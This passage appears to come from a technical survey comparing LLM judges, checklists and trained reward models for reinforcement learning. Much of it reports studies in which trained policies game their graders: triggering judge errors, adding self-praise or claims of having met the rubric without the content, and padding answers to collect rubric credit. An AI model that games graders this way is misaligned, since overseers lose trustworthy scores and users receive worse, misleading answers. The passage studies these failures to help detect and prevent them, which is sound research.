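A grader's accuracy predicts how well it can pick from a fixed set of answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. Their scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. In a smaller test for *LegalRewardBench*, graders chose among four answers from Qwen3-4B, and their results ranked them in almost the same order as the benchmark did. On two outside legal benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5's choices scored 54.3, the best trained reward model's choices scored 52.4, and a single answer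 taken without selection scored 51.0.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a weaker guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 that another training method had reached with the same preference data.

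Matching the reward model to the policy mattered more. Even with reward models that scored near the top of the benchmark, results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or if its training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the finished model. This makes ready-made reward models less attractive, since developers would have to train their own.

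One small experiment suggests that accuracy does matter for prompted judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports four GRPO runs that trained an agent to operate an Android phone and differed only in the source of the reward. The table gives each source's accuracy and the agent's best success rate on the easy tasks, both in percent.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Agent's success rate |
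|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen | 88.8 | 39.9 |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but 93.7% of the successes GPT-5.2 reported were real, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. Giving less false credit might explain why GPT-5.2 produced the better agent, although the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when compared at their final checkpoints instead of their best ones.

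### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares policies trained with each kind of grader. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training prompts came from 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, four small Qwen models wrote answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

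Every checklist also required the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. The researchers added this requirement because policies in early experiments had sometimes written an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

The policy wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model then gave each answer a score from 0 to 100 on every question, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. If a program could check a requirement exactly, they averaged its result, 0 or 100, with the judge's mean score. For question $j$ with weight $w_j$, let $\bar s_j$ be the judge's mean score and $p_j$ the program's result. The answer's total is

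$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, q_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\bar s_j + p_j}{2}$$

with $q_j = \bar s_j$ when no program applies. If a 170-word lease summary got an average of 60 from the judge for "is under 150 words", the program's 0 would lower the result to 30.

The researchers kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one question. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Unlike in GRPO, the grader scores a fixed set of answers once, before training begins.

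They repeated the training with other graders. Two were trained reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the smaller ArmoRM. Another was the same 72-billion-parameter judge without the checklist, again giving 25 scores per answer.

| Grader | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
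| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Holistic judge | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether answers satisfy the requirements in an instruction. The FollowBench column gives the "hard satisfaction rate", the percentage of answers that satisfy every requirement. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4's on more general requests, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

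Training with checklists raised all four scores. Skywork produced the best policy for general requests, beating checklists by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, but it lowered the FollowBench score. It did the most harm on requirements about content, such as a request that an answer about interest rates also consider inflation, where the policy's score fell from 60.0 to 52.8. Training with checklists raised it to 66.4.

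Skywork was nevertheless the more accurate grader on the original RewardBench, scoring 89.9 on hard chat, 93.0 on safety and 98.1 on reasoning, compared with 80.7, 71.4 and 88.5 for the checklist method. A developer choosing by these scores would have picked Skywork, even though it made the policy worse at following detailed instructions.

The size of the judge can't explain the checklists' success, because the same judge did poorly without them. In one example, when the judge scored holistically, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the mixture 0. The program that checked whether the text was in Spanish passed both.

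Adding the programs raised the FollowBench score from 73.8 to 75.3, and using the programs alone gave 73.6. Checklists that a model wrote from the instruction, without seeing any answers, led to a score of 72.8. All four scores are higher than Skywork's 69.5.

The study's title overstates its results. InFoBench and FollowBench test separate requirements, which is also what a checklist rewards. The reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, were built on Gemma and Llama models, while the policy and the checklist judge were both Qwen models. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can harm PPO training, so reward models built on Qwen might have done better. DPO also used a fixed set of answers, so the policy had little opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses, whereas it could learn them over hundreds of GRPO updates.

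### Using the same model directly or through a reward model

In an older experiment, Lee and colleagues compared a prompted judge with a reward model trained on its judgments. They trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, as the judge. For one policy, PaLM 2 XS compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model of the same size learned to predict its choices and then supplied the reward. For the other, PaLM 2 XS rated each new summary itself during training.

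Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on direct ratings to those from the policy trained with the reward model 60% of the time. They preferred the direct-rating policy's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, and the reward-model policy's summaries to the starting policy's 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. The reward model may have copied PaLM 2 XS's judgments imperfectly, and it may have become stale. It was trained on summaries written before reinforcement learning began, and the policy's later summaries looked less and less like them. Retraining it on newer summaries would help but takes time. A prompted judge does not become stale in this way, although it may still grade some of the policy's new answers badly.

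A reward model makes it easier to use a large judge, because the judge only has to label the training pairs once. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of summary pairs, while the much larger PaLM 2 L agreed on 78.0%. With labels from PaLM 2 L, the reward-model method beat the starting policy 71% of the time. That is below the 74% for direct ratings from the small model, but the researchers did not compare the two policies directly, and the difference could be chance.

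### Resistance to exploitation

Policies can exploit both kinds of grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a prompted judge's biases become part of the reward. A reward model can misjudge answers unlike its training data. No published experiment appears to have trained one policy against a frozen rubric judge and another against a conventional reward model to see which grader fails first.

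Liu and colleagues came closest in March 2026. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on these scores. Some of the smaller models learned to output the score immediately, much as a reward model does, while others learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning first. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train three policies with GRPO and had the gold judge grade the results.

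The table shows how closely the smaller judges agreed with the gold judge before any policy training, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted, no reasoning | 41.7 |
| The same with a rubric | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned, no reasoning | 87.8 |
| The same with a rubric | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to reason | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to reason | 89.3 |

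A rubric helped the prompted judge a lot, but fine-tuning helped far more. The comparison is biased towards fine-tuning, because the gold judge supplied the training labels, the rubrics and the standard the judges were measured against. A fine-tuned judge could learn the gold judge's preferences, which might differ from people's.

High agreement did not prevent reward hacking. Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually scored lower with the gold judge, while most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later. Neither rubrics from the gold judge nor penalties of various strengths for drifting from the starting policy prevented the decline.

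By contrast, when judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters had learned the gold judge's reasoning, the policies trained against them earned high scores from the gold judge by producing outputs that misled it. These outputs also misled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. The gold judge was a capable frozen model working from a prompt, so a developer can't assume that such a judge is safe to train against.

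The outcome depended more on whether a judge had learned the gold judge's reasoning than on its agreement with the gold judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason only by reinforcement learning had an agreement of 86.0, slightly above the 4-billion-parameter judge's 85.9. Yet policies trained with it showed the same decline as those trained with judges that didn't reason. So a developer can't predict how well a judge will work in training from its agreement on a fixed set of answers.

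One run in the study's appendix used Qwen3-4B as the judge, with reasoning turned on and no fine-tuning by the researchers. It had general instructions but no prompt-specific rubric. Its scores for the policies trained against it soon rose, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement. The run therefore doesn't suggest that prompted judges resist exploitation better than fine-tuned ones.

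### Cost

A reward model costs more to prepare, while a prompted judge usually costs more per answer. If $F$ is the cost of labels and training, and $c_{\text{judge}}$ and $c_{\text{RM}}$ are the costs of grading one answer, the reward model becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{judge}} - c_{\text{RM}}}$$

answers. Suppose the labels and training cost $4,000, a judge call costs 0.2 cents and a reward model's score costs 0.01 cents. The reward model becomes cheaper after about 2.1 million answers. With 2,048 answers per step, as in Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment, that takes about 1,030 steps, and Gunjal and colleagues trained for only 300. A ready-made reward model has almost no preparation cost, but it may not match the policy.

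A language model can provide the labels instead of people, and Lee and colleagues estimated that its labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

In the checklist study, grading the answers with a prompted judge took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while training the policy took about three hours. Reducing the scores per question from 25 to 5 cut grading to 40 hours. The resulting policy did about as well on InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench.

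Running a judge that reasons can take more compute than training it. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning one of their reasoning judges took an estimated 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, not counting the gold judge's labels. A full policy run lasted about 120 hours and used 32 processors for the policy and another 32 for the judge, so the judge took about 3,840 processor-hours. Using the same model without fine-tuning would have cut the judge's total compute by less than a third. Judges that output a score immediately need much less compute to run, but in this study they led to the clearest reward hacking.

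### Which one to choose

A prompted judge with a rubric is the better choice when people can state what a good answer must contain. For the lease summary, for example, a housing lawyer can list the important facts and the judge can check them against the lease. The case for a prompted judge is stronger if the subject is specialised, reference answers exist, or the requirements are likely to change. A prompted judge also suits training runs that are too short to justify the work of preparing a reward model.

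A trained reward model makes more sense when people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe it. For example, a company might have hundreds of thousands of records showing which of two chatbot replies its users preferred, but no agreed list of what made the preferred replies better. A reward model can learn from those choices and then grade millions of answers using little compute. It is likely to work best if it starts from the same model as the policy and is trained on prompts similar to the policy's.

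A developer who wants to use a large judge but can't run it at every training step can combine the two methods by having the judge label pairs for a reward model. The developer should expect to collect new labels as the policy changes. If either method would be practical on its own, a short training run with each is a better test than their benchmark scores. People, or a judge that neither run used, should grade the resulting policies.

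## How training exploits the judge's mistakes

A policy can exploit a judge's mistake without recognising it as one, because GRPO reinforces any answer that scores well.

### How a rare error becomes common

The judge's score is the sum of the answer's quality, the judge's bias and random error. Suppose one lease summary in fifty ends by assuring the tenant that it covers everything important, and the judge then tends to mark the repairs criterion as met even if the summary never mentions repairs. These summaries score a little higher than the rest of their group, so each update makes the closing sentence a little more likely. If every update raised its odds by 5%, half of all summaries would contain it after 80 updates. The judge's weights haven't changed, and it misjudges such summaries as often as before, but its overall accuracy falls because the policy now writes so many of them.

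Random errors don't spread like this, because no feature of the answer sets them off. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, explain why a policy can learn despite them. Let $r$ be 1 if an answer deserves credit and 0 if it doesn't, let $\rho^+$ be the rate of false credit and let $\rho^-$ be the rate at which the judge wrongly withholds credit. The average score is then

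$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r$$

If the judge passes 20% of undeserving answers and fails 10% of deserving ones, a deserving answer scores 0.9 on average and an undeserving one 0.2. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so the 0.2 common to both cancels. The remaining difference of 0.7 is smaller than the difference of 1 that an error-free judge would give, but it has the right sign, so the policy learns in the right direction, though more slowly.

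Experiments mostly suggest that noise in the rewards does less harm than an error the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Egashira and colleagues tested an error that a policy can learn to trigger, using a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. But noise can also do serious harm. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

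Training can only reinforce an error that the policy already triggers from time to time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first. They calculate each error's "exposure", the number of undeserved rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of answers that contain the triggering pattern, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers has an exposure of 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

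Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and seven judges. They used 14 patterns of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct. The policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 by itself, so they first fine-tuned it to write each pattern at a chosen rate. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it the one the judge accepted most often. In six further runs, they fine-tuned the policy to write just two patterns, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher $p$ or the higher $a$. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six.

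A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. In three runs with each judge on hard problems, the policy exploited a judge that was 97.9% accurate every time, but exploited one that was 93.3% accurate only once.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the policy's early answers to hard problems, compared with about two-thirds for easy ones. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem therefore stood out more from its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage of one to an easy problem. The effect may be weaker with rubrics, which give partial credit instead of accepting or rejecting the whole answer. Rubric judges also make errors without anyone planting them, because half-finished and vague answers are common before training starts.

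### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors grow in ordinary rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one, because GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference panel less often before training. Each prompt had its own rubric, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the other settings were the same in all four runs.

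Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 prompts it had not trained on. The training judge and the panel both graded these answers with the same rubrics and weights, so any gap between their scores came from differences in their verdicts.

To see what the policy was learning, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

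$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, u_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion $k$ of every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. $n_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, $u_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the criterion as unmet, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits a lease summary with stating the rent (5 points), the notice period (5) and who pays for repairs (3), and the panel unanimously rejects the notice period. The exploitation rate is then 5/13, or 38%. The measure is cautious because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if any panel member accepts it.

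| Prompts | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. That share could have risen partly because the policy was running out of real improvements, which would make errors a larger part of the new credit. But improvement also levelled off late in the medical run with the strong judge, and the undeserved share didn't rise there.

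The policy improved at first, even with the weak judge. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so a developer who watched that score alone would have seen no reason to stop training earlier.

HealthBench gave the same picture with physicians' criteria and another judge, GPT-4.1. These are the medical policies' scores on 1,000 of its conversations:

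| Step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (0.015 of 0.078), based on the checkpoint scores from Mahmoud and colleagues, who put the loss at a quarter. It still finished well above its starting point, with about 60% of the strong-judge policy's improvement.

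Using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel.

### Do the results hold up?

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up once, so they can't say how much the results would vary from run to run. All three policy sizes showed the same rise, which is a little evidence that it wasn't due to chance.

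Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with a different family of policies. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers every 20 steps. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, which tempts developers to train with the cheaper judge. They trained the policies on medical or science rubrics and tested them on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table shows the highest score Claude gave each policy and the average score it gave over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

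| Policy | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The medical declines may be partly chance, because the highest of many noisy scores will usually be above a later average. The science declines of 16 to 22 points are too large to explain this way. With the largest policy on the medical test, the score from Claude peaked around step 240, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising and reached 72%.

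That the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions matters more than the size of the gap between them. If Claude were simply stricter than GPT-4o-mini by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower throughout but would still rise and fall with GPT-4o-mini's. Claude's own errors may change as the policy's style changes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But the late answers did look worse. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science every one of them ran to the length limit. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria in the final answers, so nearly all of the gap came from criteria it wrongly marked as met.

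This replication is only partly independent, because both teams include people from the company Scale AI, share an author, used the same collection of rubrics and trained with the same weak judge. Yang and colleagues also ran each set-up only once.

Both studies rely on models to judge the quality of the answers. The panel agrees fairly well with human experts, but the experts graded answers from other models, and a policy that learns to mislead one judge may mislead others too. An experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) avoids this problem by using mathematics problems with known answers. The experiment trained a Gemma-3-12B policy on judgments of its answers by the same model, which did not see the correct solutions. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near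 24%. In the other two runs, the judge's pass rate fell slightly, so a single run could have suggested either serious exploitation or none.

The misleading answers also fooled Qwen3-4B, a judge that had supplied none of the rewards. When researchers had it regrade the answers from three of the runs, its rate of false credit rose from 35% to more than 60% in the two where exploitation had occurred. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rates may be too low if some of the policy's answers also misled the panel.

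### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also studied why the judges gave false credit. From the four runs, they collected all 53,447 cases in which a training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the judge and the panel, then wrote one sentence on what the judge had failed to check. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three main kinds. The table illustrates each kind with an invented example from the lease.

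| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion as the whole | 36.0% | States the deposit and when the landlord may keep it | "You pay a deposit of £1,400." |
| The judge treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | States that the tenant pays for appliance repairs | "You are expected to look after the appliances." |
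| The judge accepts a related idea as the required one | 29.4% | States that the notice period is two months | "You must stay for at least six months." |

In the appliance example, the judge infers who pays from a sentence that doesn't include that information. In the notice example, it accepts a minimum stay in place of a notice period because both concern when the tenant may leave.

In nearly all cases of the first kind, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that supplied only one, despite an instruction in the grading prompt not to. In the most common error of the third kind, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic, which is a broader failure than confusing two ideas.

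The weak judge gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three kinds of false credit made up nearly the same shares for both. These shares also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. The policies wrote more of the partial, suggestive and loosely relevant statements that judges had accepted from the start, and apparently didn't find new ways to earn false credit.

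Models did all of the sorting, and GPT-5.4 explained disagreements in which it had taken part as a panel member. The categories also overlap. For example, a judge that assumes the missing half of a compound criterion makes both the first and the second error. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that both judges fail in similar ways.

### Adding a known bias

In these runs, nobody knew beforehand which of the judge's biases the policy would exploit, and several may have acted together. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced a test environment called CHERRL in June 2026 to separate them. The researchers added one known bias at a time to the reward:

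$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary judge's score} + 0.5\,b$$

A second judge set $b$ to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and to 0 if it didn't. The four features were particular words, a friendly closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The ordinary score lies between 0 and 1, so an answer could gain as much from the feature as from half the rubric. Two of the study's authors graded a sample of answers by hand, and the ordinary judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average.

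The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two prompt sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were friendly closings on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these features were so rare in answers to those prompts that the policy hardly ever received the bonus. This explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' account.

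They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the average reward exceeded the ordinary score by a set margin and a set share of the high-scoring answers showed the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

To explain why some onsets came much earlier than others, they measured whether the feature already went with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They counted an answer as good if its ordinary score was above 0.5, and calculated an odds ratio:

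$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{good}) \,/\, \big(1-P(\text{feature} \mid \text{good})\big)}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{poor}) \,/\, \big(1-P(\text{feature} \mid \text{poor})\big)}$$

Suppose 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 20/80 = 0.25 among good answers and 32/68 = 0.47 among poor ones, so the odds ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, and a ratio above 1 means it is more common in good answers.

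| Prompts | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Exploitation generally began earlier where the odds ratio was higher, probably because training on the rubric also reinforces whatever accompanies good answers. Self-praise initially accompanied poor answers, so the rubric part of the reward discouraged it until the bonus outweighed that effect. However, the highest ratio was only 1.09, so no feature was strongly linked to good answers, and the features exploited early were mostly neutral. Six runs are also too few to establish a precise relationship, and the feature with the highest ratio had only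 the third-earliest onset.

A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier. For the particular-words feature on HealthBench, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. How fast a feature then spread depended more on how easily the policy could produce it. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The layout also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whatever the size of the bonus. The particular words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps.

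Exploitation also damaged the policy's real performance. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The policy rewarded for particular words scored 44.4 and the one rewarded for friendly closings scored 43.2, so both lost most of the benefit of training. On VerInstruct, all three policies that exploited a bonus were worse at following instructions than the untrained model.

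A general benchmark could easily miss this damage. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. But its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7.

These biases were artificial and unusually valuable to the policy, so the onset steps are weak evidence of when exploitation would begin with an unmodified judge. CHERRL also reports only one run for each combination of feature, prompts and bonus.

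Similar self-praise has also appeared without any added bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science rubrics with an unmodified Qwen3-32B as the judge. They first trained one policy to imitate answers from a larger model that was given the rubric, which may have taught it to write about meeting requirements. During reinforcement learning, its answers increasingly contained claims of meeting the rubric without the content to support them. By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

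One prompt was for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy wrote that the derivation was complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and the judge gave the answer full marks. A policy prepared differently gave the actual formula and scored 0.648.

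## How training exploits gaps in the rubric

A policy could get worse at anything the rubric doesn't mention, even if the judge never made a mistake. Suppose the developer deletes the 150-word limit from the lease rubric. The remaining criteria cover the rent (5 points), the notice period (5), repairs (3) and invented claims (−5). One summary states the three facts in 100 words. Another is also accurate, but it takes 900 words and puts the notice period between the meter's serial number and the managing agent's postal address. Both summaries earn 18 points out of 18, although a tenant could easily miss the notice period in the second. With the word limit, the long summary would have scored 18 out of 20 and the short one 20.

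If the long and short summaries always tied, training wouldn't teach the policy to write long ones. But the policy writes without access to the rubric, so it can't include only the facts that will earn points. Suppose one lease in five has a rubric with an extra 3-point criterion about parking. On those leases the long summary scores 21 out of 21 and the short one scores 18. On the others they tie. Extra true facts sometimes earn points and never lose any, so over many leases training favours long summaries.

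The judge marks the criterion for invented claims as either met or not met, so a summary with ten invented claims loses the same 5 points as a summary with one.

Longer answers seem to score higher mainly because they cover more criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to get higher scores from all six judges (rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74). But two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868, even though the first wrote about 230 characters per answer and the second about 520.

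### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge. For 500 prompts, they compared its final answers with the original model's. The three models on the reference panel chose the better answer in each pair, once with the prompt's rubric and once without it.

The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both tests produced a majority winner, the panel chose the trained policy when it had the rubric and the original when it didn't. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so a more capable judge would not obviously help.

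The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model when they were judged without a rubric.

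### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded answers for what they contained and rarely penalised them for faults. A language model classified the 12,956 criteria for these prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalise a fault or require the judge to check whether claims are true, carried 8.6%, and about 1% was unclassified.

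The table shows how often the original model and the trained policy met each type. All figures are percentages.

| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a particular fact | Presence | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists certain items | Presence | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has a certain style | Presence | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
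| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Avoids a named fault | Absence | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Contains no false claims | Absence | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add because a policy can end almost any medical answer by advising the user to see a doctor. Overall, the share of presence criteria that the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

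Rubrics have gaps because nobody can list every way an answer could mislead or go off topic, even though an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims, not from making each claim less carefully.

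These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues stress, so they don't show that the shortage of absence criteria made the answers worse. Testing this would require training policies on the same prompts with a different balance of criteria and comparing the results.

The trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench. Its shorter answers there, at about 3,400 characters, are a likelier reason than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria. The researchers consider the small drop consistent with that balance, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

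An experiment in *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to reason over long documents, comes closer to testing the cause. The standard method gives rubric credit only if the final answer is correct. When the researchers gave rubric credit whether or not the answer was correct, the combined reward ended up higher, but the average score on their benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 57.1. The researchers say this encouraged the policy to list likely-looking names from the documents instead of solving the question.

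Rubric training can shorten answers instead of lengthening them. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a health model's answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 364 after training with the paper's rubric rewards, and 425 after training with human-written rubrics. *Health-SCORE* cautions that short answers can exploit a rubric in other ways.

### Are judges without a rubric more reliable?

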